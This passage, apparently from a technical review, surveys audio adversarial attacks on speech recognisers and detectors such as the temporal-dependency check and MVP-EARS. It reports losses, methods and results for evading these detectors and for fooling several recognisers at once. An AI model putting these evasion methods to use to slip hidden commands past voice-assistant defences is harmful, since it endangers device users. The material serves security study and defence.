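Here t_pre is the beginning of the target text, cut to the length of the recogniser's current transcription of the first part of the audio. Suppose the target is "this is an adversarial example" and the first half is currently transcribed as "thes on adequate", which has 16 characters including spaces. The attack then pushes the first half towards the first 16 characters of the target, "this is an adver". If the transcription of the first half later gets shorter or longer, so does t_pre. The check compares texts of that length, so any beginning of the target will pass, and the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how many letters should fall before the cut.

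The attack has to take the beginning from the target, not from the current transcript of the whole recording. That transcript may still be wrong, and the two losses would then conflict. The full transcript will eventually match the target, so the attack can aim at the target's beginning from the start.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the random version of the check, which they considered the hardest. Every perturbation had to work for cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at once, and they hoped it would then also work for cuts in between. They report that it did, but give no figures for particular cuts. The attack lowered the loudness limit only when the recogniser returned the exact target for the whole recording and the first parts also matched exactly. This is stricter than necessary, because the check tolerates small differences and its source code ignores spaces when it counts edits.

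The attack produced the target text and fooled the detector in 100% of cases. Because an unlimited attack should reach 100% anyway, Tramèr and colleagues regard the size of the perturbation as the more informative result. Its median peak was 41 without the check and 46 with it, on a scale with 65,536 possible values, which is an increase of 12%, or about 1 dB. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, the perturbation's relative loudness would rise from about −48 to −47 dB. Carlini and Wagner needed about 10 dB more to make their examples survive faint random noise, so the check hinders an attacker less than adding noise to the recording does.

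The first evaluation had the right idea, but its implementation did not work. The later attack succeeded with equal weights for the two losses, so the single constant was probably not the problem. The remaining possible causes are the handling of the loudness limit and perhaps a fixed length for t_k.

An exact match can also push the AUC below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Suppose that 40% of clean recordings show some mismatch because the cut damages a word, and that no adversarial recording shows any. An adversarial recording then never scores higher than a clean one and ties with 60% of them. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.30. Because the adversarial recordings look more consistent than the clean ones, tightening the threshold would only flag more clean recordings.

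The attacker can evade the check with little extra difficulty because the CTC loss allows the letters of the target text to be placed in many ways. Many of these alignments still pass the check when the audio is cut, and once the loss favours them, the optimiser can find one near the original solution.

Tramèr and colleagues released their code, but their section on the check does not name the recogniser or give the number of recordings, so the exact scope of their result is unclear. Hussain and colleagues, who used the result to argue for a different detector, also call the first evaluation incomplete. The check did well on newer recognisers in tests by Pizarro and colleagues, but this does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues' result, because the attacks in those tests did not take the check into account.

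### Attacks that do not imitate the check

In 2020, two other groups published ways to get around the check without including the detector's cuts in the attack's loss function. The random version of the check hides the cut from the attacker, but these attacks don't use that information.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, limit each sample of the perturbation to a fixed share of the original sample:

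|δ_i / x_i| < B, with B = 0.2

A sample of 1,000 can change by up to 200, and a sample of 10 by up to 2. The perturbation therefore gets louder and quieter with the speech and almost disappears in pauses, where listeners would notice it most. The researchers expected that keeping the original waveform's shape would also preserve its temporal dependency.

They attacked Wav2letter+, a convolutional recogniser, and their examples look quite different from those Yang and colleagues caught. When the target is "transfer to bob ten dollars", the recogniser transcribes the first half of the audio as "transfer to bob", and when it is "please delete the last transaction record", as "please delete the last". With a cut at 1/2, the check's AUC was 0.524 by WER and 0.507 by CER. It did somewhat better at other cuts, with AUCs by WER of 0.770 at 2/3, 0.573 at 3/4, 0.575 at 4/5 and 0.755 at 5/6.

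Zhang and colleagues conclude that the check performs poorly on their examples, but the results for the longest common prefix support this conclusion less strongly. Its AUC was 0.609 at 1/2 but 0.885 at 2/3 and 0.835 at 3/4, so a defender using that measure would still catch many of the examples.

The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. The scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the Carlini–Wagner attack match those of Yang and colleagues on DeepSpeech, a recurrent network. Wav2letter+ is a convolutional network, which computes each output from a limited stretch of audio, and this may make any attack on it more consistent when the audio is cut. The paper does not report results for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on Wav2letter+, which would be needed to separate the effect of the clipping from that of the recogniser.

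In *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, Liu and Ditzler attack DeepSpeech itself, starting from its structure. DeepSpeech has one LSTM that reads the recording forward and another that reads it backward. In each frame, an LSTM adds W·a, computed from the current input a, to U·h, computed from the hidden state h, which carries memory from the neighbouring frame. In the backward LSTM, that memory comes from later sounds, so cutting off the end of a recording changes the memory.

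Their attack makes the memory matter less. It adds a third term to the CTC loss and the size of the perturbation:

Σ_z Σ_i ( ‖U_z h_i‖² − ‖W_z a_i‖² )

where i runs over the frames and z over the LSTM's four gates, the units that control what it stores and passes on. Minimising this term shrinks the contribution of the backward LSTM's memory and enlarges that of the current sound. The more each letter depends on the sound at that moment, the less a missing ending can affect it.

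Liu and Ditzler used the 100 Common Voice clips from the original Carlini–Wagner experiments and tried cuts from 0.3 to 0.95. For most settings, their examples had lower word and character error rates between the two transcripts than Carlini–Wagner examples, and Liu and Ditzler report that this made their examples significantly harder to detect. The advantage grew when they gave the new term more weight.

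One detail of the method is puzzling. If Φ₁ is the sum of the CTC loss and the perturbation's size, and Φ₂ is the new term, the printed objective is

α · Φ₁ / (Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α) · Φ₂ / (Φ₁ + Φ₂)

The two fractions always add up to 1, so with α = 0.5 the objective equals 0.5 for every perturbation, and an optimiser would have no gradient to follow. Liu and Ditzler tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so their program may have treated the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this first.

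This attack requires full access to a recogniser with an LSTM, whereas the loss used by Tramèr and colleagues works with any recogniser through which the attacker can compute gradients. The attack is interesting mainly because it supports the explanation of why the check works on DeepSpeech. Reducing the network's dependence on later sounds made the adversarial transcripts more consistent, as we would expect if that dependence had caused part of the mismatch.

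### Removing signal instead of adding it

The attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* instead aims to prevent accurate transcription, for example by a government's software listening to a dissident's phone calls. Any wrong transcript will do. The paper's title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville".

The attack needs no gradients. It splits the recording into frequency components with a Fourier transform, deletes every component weaker than some threshold, and rebuilds the audio from the rest with an inverse transform. A binary search finds a good threshold in at most 15 queries, raising it if the recogniser still gets the words right and lowering it to recover some sound quality if not. A second version of the attack splits the signal with singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording itself.

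Altering a single speech sound can be enough to cause a transcription error. Google's service transcribed "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple" after the attack changed one sound. People understood altered speech much better. In a telephone listening test with 61 participants, mean accuracy was 0.90 for altered passages and 0.98 for ordinary ones. The researchers call this difference insignificant because they had set a 1% significance level in advance, but it would be significant at the more common 5% level.

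The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the check, so the check's AUC of 0.527 against this attack does not measure its resistance to an informed attacker. They altered the whole recording because they believed this would disturb its temporal dependency as much as possible, which should have made detection easier, but the check still performed barely better than chance.

A targeted attacker has to keep two transcripts of a chosen text consistent, and an adaptive test measures how much harder this makes the attack. An untargeted attacker doesn't have this constraint, and when both transcripts contain the same mistakes, a better threshold or a less predictable cut would not help the defender. The researchers point out that the attacker can also delete less of the signal to avoid empty transcripts, which a defender might notice.

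Tramèr and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of their evaluation, arguing that they typically cause only misspellings. That is reasonable for a voice assistant but not for a surveillance system, where the attacker's only aim is to garble the transcript.

### Repairs that remain untested

The first repair was to choose the cut at random, but the attack with three simultaneous cuts defeated it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes more generally that randomness rarely helps a defence that was not designed around it in a principled way.

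A defender could instead test many cuts on every recording. If an adversarial example passes a random cut nine times in ten, and the cuts are independent, it passes ten of them only about 35% of the time. But cuts of the same recording are not independent, and an attack that passes every cut would still go undetected. Ten cuts would also create ten chances to damage a word in a clean recording, so the defender would have to tolerate more disagreement. The computing load favours the attacker too. Ten evenly spaced cuts give the recogniser about five extra recordings' worth of audio to process. The attacker must process this extra audio at each optimisation step, but only for the recordings they attack, while the defender must process it for every recording from every user.

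The closest experiment is in *SA* (2022), which studies attacks on software that tells synthetic speech from real speech. Existing attacks lost much of their effect when the researchers clipped the adversarial recordings or spliced them with themselves. The researchers then designed a "sliding attack" whose examples still fooled black-box models after such editing. These models return a label rather than a transcript, so the result does not carry over directly, but the pattern is the same as in speech recognition, where cutting defeats attacks unless they are designed to withstand it.

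Liu and Ditzler mention that Yang and colleagues never tried removing the beginning of a recording, which would disturb the forward LSTM as removing the end disturbs the backward one. Tramèr and colleagues suggest another variant as an exercise. The defender splits the audio in half, transcribes each half, joins the two texts, and compares the result with the transcript of the whole recording. This would cover the last word of a command, which the original check never examines when the cut is at 1/2.

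None of these studies tested many simultaneous cuts, a missing beginning or the two-halves variant against an attacker who knew about them. Against the two-halves variant, the attacker could use a loss with one term for the whole recording and one for each half, and let the point where the target text divides move during the optimisation. The concatenation attack had no term for the whole recording, so its failure does not show that this attack would fail. The defender would also have a problem with ordinary speech, because a cut in the middle of a word can damage both halves. For the sentence about the rats, the transcript of the left half would end in "raps", and that of the right half might start with a stray sound from the same word.

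## How does comparing several speech recognisers expose an attack?

An adversarial example made for one recogniser usually fails on another, so a defender can run several recognisers on the same recording and raise an alarm if their transcripts disagree. The temporal-dependency check compares two transcripts from the same recogniser, so an attacker who can manipulate that model's output can manipulate both. With different recognisers, the attacker has to fool several models with a single perturbation. The next section covers whether real attacks can do this.

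Zeng, Su and colleagues built a detector of this kind called MVP-EARS. They described it in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) and presented it in 2019 at DSN, a conference on dependable computer systems.

### Multiversion programming

The idea comes from multiversion programming, a software engineering method that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced in 1977. Separate teams write several programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side on the same input, and the system compares their results at set checkpoints. If two flight-control programs set a flap to 5 degrees and a third sets it to 50, the system can follow the majority and treat the third as faulty. Engineers use the method in modern airliners. It can also reveal an attack that exploits an unknown bug in one program, because the others probably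 don't have the same bug and will give a different result.

The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 and found that it did not hold, because independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Existing speech recognisers suit multiversion programming because companies have already built them separately to do the same job. They differ in network design, parameters and training data. Zeng and colleagues treat an adversarial example like an exploit written for one program, which should fail on the others. But recognisers could also share weaknesses, for example because many of them compute similar features from the audio.

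### The pipeline

MVP-EARS has one target recogniser, which is the one the attacker wants to fool, and one or more auxiliary recognisers. It takes four steps for each recording:

1. Transcribe the recording with every recogniser.
2. Convert each transcript to a phonetic code, which represents how the words sound.
3. Measure the similarity between the target's code and each auxiliary's code, which gives one score per auxiliary.
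4. Pass the scores to a classifier, which labels the recording clean or adversarial.

The target was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, because the Carlini–Wagner attack was written for that version. The auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one of the paper's examples, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker's target text is "a sight for sore eyes". Only DeepSpeech 0.1.0 returns the target text. Google and Amazon both transcribe the speech correctly. The perturbation also causes an error in DeepSpeech 0.1.1, but the result, "I wish you live", is very different from the target text.

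MVP-EARS compares the outputs of several recognisers, as multiversion programming does with programs, but it doesn't take a vote. It raises an alarm without trying to work out what the speaker said, although two of the four recognisers in this example got it right. ROVER, which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997, does vote on transcripts. It lines up the transcripts of several recognisers and picks the most common word at each position. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) uses ROVER in a defence, but feeds it repeated outputs of one model instead of the outputs of different recognisers.

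The phonetic code prevents some false alarms, because two recognisers may spell the same sound differently. In their conference slides, Zeng and colleagues give the example of "pear" and "pair", which have a similarity of 1 after encoding.

### Measuring similarity

The similarity measure is Jaro–Winkler, which runs from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. For texts a and b,

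J = ⅓ · ( m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m )

JW = J + 0.1 · L · (1 − J)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts, m is the number of matching characters, t is half the number of matching characters that come in a different order, and L is the length of the beginning that the texts share, up to 4. Two characters match only if they are the same and stand close enough together. The largest distance allowed is half the length of the longer text, rounded down, minus 1. If no characters match, the score is 0. The second formula gives extra credit to texts that start the same way, and 0.1 is its usual weight.

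The words "rats" and "raps", which DeepSpeech confused in an earlier example, have three matching letters, r, a and s, in the same order, so m = 3 and t = 0. Then J = ⅓ · (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/3) = 0.833. Both words begin with "ra", so L = 2 and JW = 0.833 + 0.1 · 2 · 0.167 = 0.87.

Unrelated sentences can have high similarity scores. Without phonetic encoding, "i wish you wouldn't" and "a sight for sore eyes" have eight matching characters: an i, an s, an h, two o's and three spaces. Three of these are out of order, so t = 1.5. The sentences are 19 and 21 characters long, so the Jaro similarity is J = ⅓ · (8/19 + 8/21 + 6.5/8) = 0.54. They start with different letters, so the Jaro-Winkler similarity, JW, is also 0.54. A useful threshold therefore has to be well above one half.

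Zeng and colleagues chose the similarity measure by comparing Jaro–Winkler with two others, each with and without phonetic encoding, on 960 test recordings. Jaro–Winkler with encoding made one or two errors, depending on the auxiliaries. The alternatives made between two and eight, except for the Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets overlap. Without encoding, it made 39 errors when the auxiliaries were Google and Amazon, and 38 of them were false alarms. Encoding reduced the false alarms to three. It made much less difference to Jaro–Winkler, and gaps of one or two recordings are too small to show which measure is best.

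### Results on real attacks

The clean set had 2,400 recordings from LibriSpeech, and the adversarial set had 2,400 examples, all of which fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Of the adversarial examples, 1,800 were white-box examples made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner supplied 990 of these, and Zeng and colleagues made the other 810. The remaining 600 were black-box examples made with the attack of Taori and colleagues, which could insert only two words. A white-box example took 18 minutes on average to generate, and a black-box example took 90 minutes.

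The main classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of points with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

| Auxiliary recognisers | Accuracy | Clean recordings flagged | Attacks missed |
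|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google, Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

With all three auxiliaries, the detector wrongly flagged one clean recording and missed five attacks. With Amazon alone, it made about 14 errors, so adding the other two recognisers prevented about eight errors in 4,800 recordings. The type of classifier also made little difference. With all three auxiliaries, a classifier that takes a vote among the ten most similar training examples reached 99.86% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 99.84%.

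The detector doesn't need examples of attacks. In another test, Zeng and colleagues used a single auxiliary recogniser and set a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of the clean recordings. The thresholds were 0.88 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, 0.82 for Google and 0.85 for Amazon, and the detectors caught between 99.83% and 100% of the attacks. With two or three auxiliaries, classifiers trained only on white-box attacks caught at least 99.17% of the black-box ones, and those trained only on black-box attacks caught at least 99.89% of the white-box ones. This is an advantage over a network trained to recognise the perturbation itself, which may learn features specific to one attack method.

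The auxiliary recogniser has to be accurate, however. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which made many mistakes on their clean recordings, detection accuracy fell below 80%. Each mistake lowers the similarity score of a clean recording because different recognisers make different mistakes, whereas both transcripts in the temporal-dependency check come from the same recogniser.

The low false-alarm rate depends on the clean recordings being easy to transcribe. They all came from the part of LibriSpeech with the clearest audiobook speech. The attacks that Carlini and Wagner supplied probably started from Common Voice clips, on which DeepSpeech makes far more mistakes. Clean Common Voice clips would have been a fairer comparison for those attacks, and would probably have caused more false alarms.

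Zeng and colleagues also suggest that a defender need not worry about how similar the recognisers are, because DeepSpeech 0.1.1 works well as an auxiliary despite having the same architecture as the target, version 0.1.0. This is doubtful, because the examples were optimised for version 0.1.0 alone, and Carlini–Wagner examples are so fragile that a small change to the model can break them. Both versions are open source, so an attacker who knows about the detector can compute gradients through both.

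The test of untargeted attacks is weaker because it used loud, ordinary noise rather than computed perturbations. The researchers added noise with about four times the power of the speech to 118 Common Voice clips. People could still understand the clips, but the recogniser's WER rose above 80%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean recordings, the detector caught more than 90% of the noisy clips. This is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks like the genetic one that defeated the temporal-dependency check. The result also implies that the detector would flag a genuine user who spoke in a very noisy room.

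### Training on invented scores

The detector could fail if one recording fooled both the target and some of the auxiliaries. Zeng and colleagues tried to prepare for such attacks before anyone had made them. With three auxiliaries, the classifier receives only three similarity scores and no audio, so they could invent the scores that a more capable attack would produce.

They reasoned that if an attack fools both the target and Google, both recognisers return the attacker's command, so their transcripts agree as well as they would on clean speech. Google's score should then look like a clean recording's, while the other two auxiliaries' scores stay low. For example, a clean recording might score (0.98, 0.96, 0.97) and an ordinary attack (0.55, 0.52, 0.54). An attack that also fools Google, the second auxiliary, might score (0.55, 0.96, 0.54).

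The researchers put the scores of their 2,400 clean recordings in one pool and those of their 2,400 attacks in another. They then built 2,400 vectors to represent each of six types of attack. Three types fool the target and one auxiliary, and three fool the target and two auxiliaries. For each auxiliary, they drew a random score from the clean pool if the attack fools it and from the attack pool if it doesn't.

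A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.83% of the vectors with one fooled auxiliary. When two auxiliaries were fooled, so that three of the four recognisers agreed on the command, it caught only 36.79% of the vectors for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google, 30.33% for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon, and 65.17% for Google and Amazon. The real attacks all had three low scores, so the detector was never trained on an attack with only one.

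Training a detector on one type of invented vector did not reliably help it catch the others. A detector trained on vectors in which Google and Amazon were fooled caught only 10.08% of the vectors in which DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google were fooled. It had learned to treat a low score for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the sign of an attack, but that score was high in the second set.

The researchers therefore trained a "comprehensive" detector on all three types of invented attack that fool two auxiliary recognisers. It classified 97.22% of the test vectors correctly, missing 2.08% of the invented attacks and flagging 3.47% of the clean recordings. It also caught every real attack and every invented attack that fools one auxiliary.

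A detector that treats any single low score as evidence of an attack raises many more false alarms than the original detector, flagging 3.47% of clean recordings instead of 0.04%. One auxiliary recogniser's mistake on ordinary speech can be enough to trigger an alarm, so each added recogniser is another possible source of false alarms. In the original detector, adding auxiliaries slightly improved accuracy because the other scores could outweigh a bad one.

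Zeng and colleagues state plainly that they used invented scores and made no audio for this experiment. Those scores can't support their description of the detector as a giant step ahead of attackers. The attack pool holds scores from perturbations aimed only at DeepSpeech 0.1.0. A perturbation strong enough to fool three recognisers might also push the fourth partway towards the command, producing a middling score that is rare in either pool. Drawing the scores independently is also unrealistic, because a recording that is difficult for one recogniser is often difficult for the others.

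The comprehensive detector used 7,200 clean vectors, but the paper describes only 2,400 clean recordings. If the researchers used each recording three times, copies of the same vector could have ended up in both the training and the test set, making the reported false-alarm rate too low.

None of the vectors represented an attack that fools all four recognisers. Such an attack would make their transcripts agree as they do on clean speech, so no classifier could detect it from these scores.

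### When the spoken words resemble the command

Zeng and colleagues admit that the detector will probably fail if the spoken text is very similar to the attacker's command, because even the auxiliaries' correct transcripts will resemble the target's.

Suppose the spoken sentence is "lock the front door" and the target recogniser returns "unlock the front door". All 19 characters of the spoken sentence match, in order, among the 21 of the command. Comparing plain letters gives J = ⅓ · (19/19 + 19/21 + 19/19) = 0.97, with no bonus for a shared beginning because the first letters differ. This is far above the thresholds of 0.82 to 0.88, although the two commands have opposite meanings. Nobody ran this attack on MVP-EARS, but the formula shows why it would be hard to catch. A similarity measure based on letters or sounds doesn't give extra weight to the syllable that changes what the device does.

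The researchers answer that MVP-EARS still restricts attackers considerably. The attacks of 2018 could hide any command in any recording, whereas an attacker facing MVP-EARS has to start from speech that sounds like the command. This rules out hiding "open the front door" in a weather report. The restriction matters less to an attacker who can choose or record the speech, since a listener would hear only a harmless command.

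*Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019) trains a single convolutional network to tell adversarial from clean audio, without comparing transcripts. This detector was also less accurate when the spoken and target sentences shared more speech sounds.

### A weaker recogniser as a guard

Running several large recognisers on every recording takes a lot of computation, and a small device may not have room for them. Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial command detection using parallel Speech Recognition systems*, proposed a version for voice assistants that needs less computation. The main recogniser supplies the transcript, and a simpler "protection" recogniser only checks it. If the word error rate between the two transcripts is above a threshold, the assistant rejects the command.

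The researchers assume that the attacker has full access to the main recogniser but none to the protection recogniser. They assume full access to the main one because a company cannot keep a model secret if it runs on millions of devices. To keep the protection recogniser secret, the company would retrain it often on different data, which is practical only if the model is small.

They tested the idea on 20 adversarial commands, which they hid in music using the psychoacoustic attack on Kaldi, and 20 clean commands, which they generated with Google's text-to-speech service. The main recogniser was a version of Kaldi with a neural network, trained on readings from the Wall Street Journal. The table gives the word error rates of the four protection recognisers, measured against the intended command, and the AUC of the resulting detectors:

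| Protection recogniser | WER on clean commands | WER on adversarial commands | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocketsphinx, designed for handheld devices | 63.01% | 139.73% | 0.898 |
| Newer Kaldi network, different training data | 73.28% | 98.63% | 0.833 |
| Older statistical Kaldi model, same training data | 44.52% | 97.26% | 0.889 |
| Older statistical Kaldi model, half the training data | 47.94% | 100% | 0.773 |

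None of the attacks transferred from the main recogniser to the protection recognisers. The main recogniser transcribed the attacker's commands with a word error rate of only 12.33%, while the protection recognisers returned either nonsense or almost nothing. Pocketsphinx often produced more words than the command contained.

Detection was still far less reliable than in MVP-EARS, largely because the main recogniser had a WER of 39.73% on clean commands, so the two transcripts often disagreed when there was no attack. This fits Zeng and colleagues' result with Kaldi and suggests that a poor recogniser is not good enough as a guard. With Pocketsphinx, a threshold that flagged none of the clean commands caught half of the attacks.

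Cheng and colleagues also say that the system can detect all the adversarial commands and that false alarms do not prevent normal use. But its AUC is below 1, so no single threshold can catch every attack and pass every clean command. Finding no false alarms among only 20 clean commands is also weak evidence that they are rare. If the system wrongly flagged one in seven clean commands, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no false alarms.

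The researchers consider the model trained on half the data comparable to the one trained on all of it, although their AUCs are 0.773 and 0.889. With so few recordings, each figure has a margin of error of at least ±0.1, which is too large to tell whether the smaller training set worsens performance. Halving the data shortened training by 22%.

All the attacks were also in music, while all the clean commands were in synthetic speech. A weak recogniser may return nonsense for any song, with or without a hidden command. Testing unaltered songs would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the perturbation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the use of music and the small sample as limitations.

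### Choosing recognisers that differ

In *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026), perturbations made with CTC loss for one recogniser raised another's word error rate from 2% on clean speech to as much as 19%. The two recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both learn from untranscribed speech and process the raw waveform. The perturbations did not transfer to Whisper-small, which has different input features, training and decoder. This result favours comparing recognisers with different designs.

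*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) shows that adversarial audio made on one recogniser can also cause errors in recognisers with different architectures. Its attack changes speech features and then rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. Examples made on Whisper-small caused errors in other sizes of Whisper and in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, while people transcribed them with a WER of only 5.47%.

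Both results concern recognition errors rather than commands chosen by the attacker. A detector like MVP-EARS may still catch an attack that causes errors in two recognisers. If one returns "front store" and the other "fun to pour", the transcripts disagree and the detector can raise an alarm. It misses the attack only if the recognisers make much the same mistake, as they would if a targeted attack worked on all of them.

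## Can one recording fool several speech recognisers at once?

One recording can fool several speech recognisers at once, at least when they learned from speech in similar ways. In 2022, researchers made recordings that caused two modern recognisers to transcribe most of an attacker's chosen sentence. Other recognisers, not used to make the recordings, often transcribed much of it too. The MVP-EARS defence relies on such recordings being hard to make.

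How hard they are to make depends on what the attacker has. An attacker who has only one of the recognisers can lower its loss on the target text, ℓ₁(x + δ, t), and hope that the result transfers to the others. An attacker who has the weights of every recogniser doesn't need transfer, because they can add up the losses:

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + ℓ₁(x + δ, t) + ℓ₂(x + δ, t) + …

The sum of the recognisers' losses is low only if each loss is low, so the optimiser searches for a perturbation that fools all of them. A set of recognisers could therefore resist transferred attacks well and still be fooled by an attack optimised against all of them together.

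### The failed attempts of 2018

Zeng and colleagues tried to make transferable examples and failed three times. In one trial, they took songs in which CommanderSong had hidden a command for Kaldi and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on them so that DeepSpeech would return the same command. The resulting recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. In another, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and the attack of Taori and colleagues in succession, one against DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and the other against 0.1.1, but no recording fooled both versions. Finally, they changed one Kaldi setting, the frame-subsampling factor, from 1 to 3, and CommanderSong's examples for the original Kaldi failed on the altered copy.

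Running two attacks in succession was unlikely to produce a recording that fooled both recognisers. The second attack has no loss term for the first recogniser, so it can undo the first attack's effect, and small changes easily break Carlini–Wagner examples. Both versions of DeepSpeech are open source, so Zeng and colleagues could have minimised the sum of the two losses, but they do not describe trying this. Their results are evidence that existing examples did not transfer, but do not establish the much stronger claim that no recording can fool two recognisers.

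### Why attacks on older recognisers did not transfer

The 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues noted that most papers on attacks did not test for transfer between recognisers, and that attempts at transfer had largely failed in those that did. In the survey's own experiments, targeted attacks did not transfer even between recognisers trained with the same data, settings and random seed.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the causes. They started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whichever part they removed or changed. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, that transcribes a spoken digit from one to nine. They trained five copies in the same way and counted how often an adversarial example made for one copy produced the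 same wrong digit on another. The rate was 42%. Then they changed one thing at a time and retrained:

| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter for each frame | 99% |
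| A vocabulary of 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in each clip instead of one | 4% |

Transfer is hard when the output is a sequence, because a few wrong frames are enough to spoil a word. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer in 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of cases, which is close to the drop from 42% to 4% for four digits. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two chances in a million.

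Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably stay robust to transferred attacks of this kind, because they need to handle sequences and large vocabularies. However, recognisers don't need recurrent networks or cepstral coefficients, and removing either made transfer easier. Newer recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 use neither. The multiplication is also valid only if success on one word is unrelated to success on the next, which would not be true if two recognisers had learned much the same features.

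### A joint attack on self-supervised recognisers

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which shares an author with that study, soon provided a strong counterexample. It describes attacks on recognisers that use self-supervised learning. These networks first learn from untranscribed speech, typically by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Developers then fine-tune them on a smaller amount of transcribed speech.

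The attack minimises the summed losses of two of these recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. Olivier and colleagues took 85 sentences from LibriSpeech, each three to seven seconds long, and gave each one a target sentence of similar length. They ran 10,000 optimisation steps and kept the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third recogniser, Data2Vec Base, to avoid one that fits the first two too closely. They also found that transfer improved greatly when they kept the loudness limit fixed rather than lowering it after each success as Carlini and Wagner had done.

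They measured success as 1 minus the word error rate (WER) against the target text, with a minimum of 0. A score of 80% means that roughly four words in five were right, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the sentences were perfect. The untargeted score is the WER against what the speaker said, capped at 100%. The table shows the two recognisers in the loss function and a selection of the others:

| Recogniser | Speech used for self-supervised learning | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
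|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (in the loss) | Libri-Light, 60,000 hours | 88.0% | 100% |
| HuBERT Large (in the loss) | Libri-Light, 60,000 hours | 87.2% | 100% |
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light, 60,000 hours | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 66% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
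| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The first two rows show how well a joint attack works on this pair of recognisers. The other rows show transfer, where the success rate falls as the training speech becomes less like that of the two attacked models. Libri-Light and LibriSpeech both consist of audiobooks. For recognisers without self-supervised learning, a score of 6% or 7% probably means little, since two unrelated sentences can share a few common words.

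The perturbations were not especially quiet. On average they carried a thousandth of the recording's energy, and their largest sample could reach about 490 on the 16-bit scale. The adaptive attack on the temporal-dependency check had a median peak of 46, although it targeted a different recogniser and kept lowering the limit on the perturbation's size. Olivier and colleagues did not look for the quietest perturbation that fools both models, so it is unknown how much louder a perturbation must be to fool a second recogniser as well.

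### Why pretraining makes recognisers alike

Self-supervised models are also larger and more accurate than DeepSpeech, and either difference might have explained the result. To test this, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained with and without self-supervised learning. They ran a shorter attack on one version at a time and scored it by character.

Adversarial examples made on pretrained versions with 960 hours of transcribed speech scored between 25% and 47% on versions with different pretraining, but only 7% to 11% on versions without pretraining. Examples made on versions without pretraining scored 19% to 23% on other versions without pretraining and 2% to 4% on pretrained ones. Two random sentences have a character error rate of about 80% to 85%, which would count as a success of 15% to 20%, so the scores of 19% to 23% are barely above chance. The scores of 2%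 to 4% are well below chance, and the paper does not explain why.

Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The versions without pretraining had WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech. A pretrained version with only ten hours of transcribed speech had a similar WER, 11.1%, yet examples from differently pretrained models still scored about 43% on it. Examples made with this weaker recogniser scored only 13% and 6% on the two larger pretrained models, so an attacker does best with an accurate model of their own.

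The attacks also relied on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. Without it, the optimiser fooled the attacked model faster, but the examples no longer transferred. Dropout did not help with recognisers trained without self-supervised learning.

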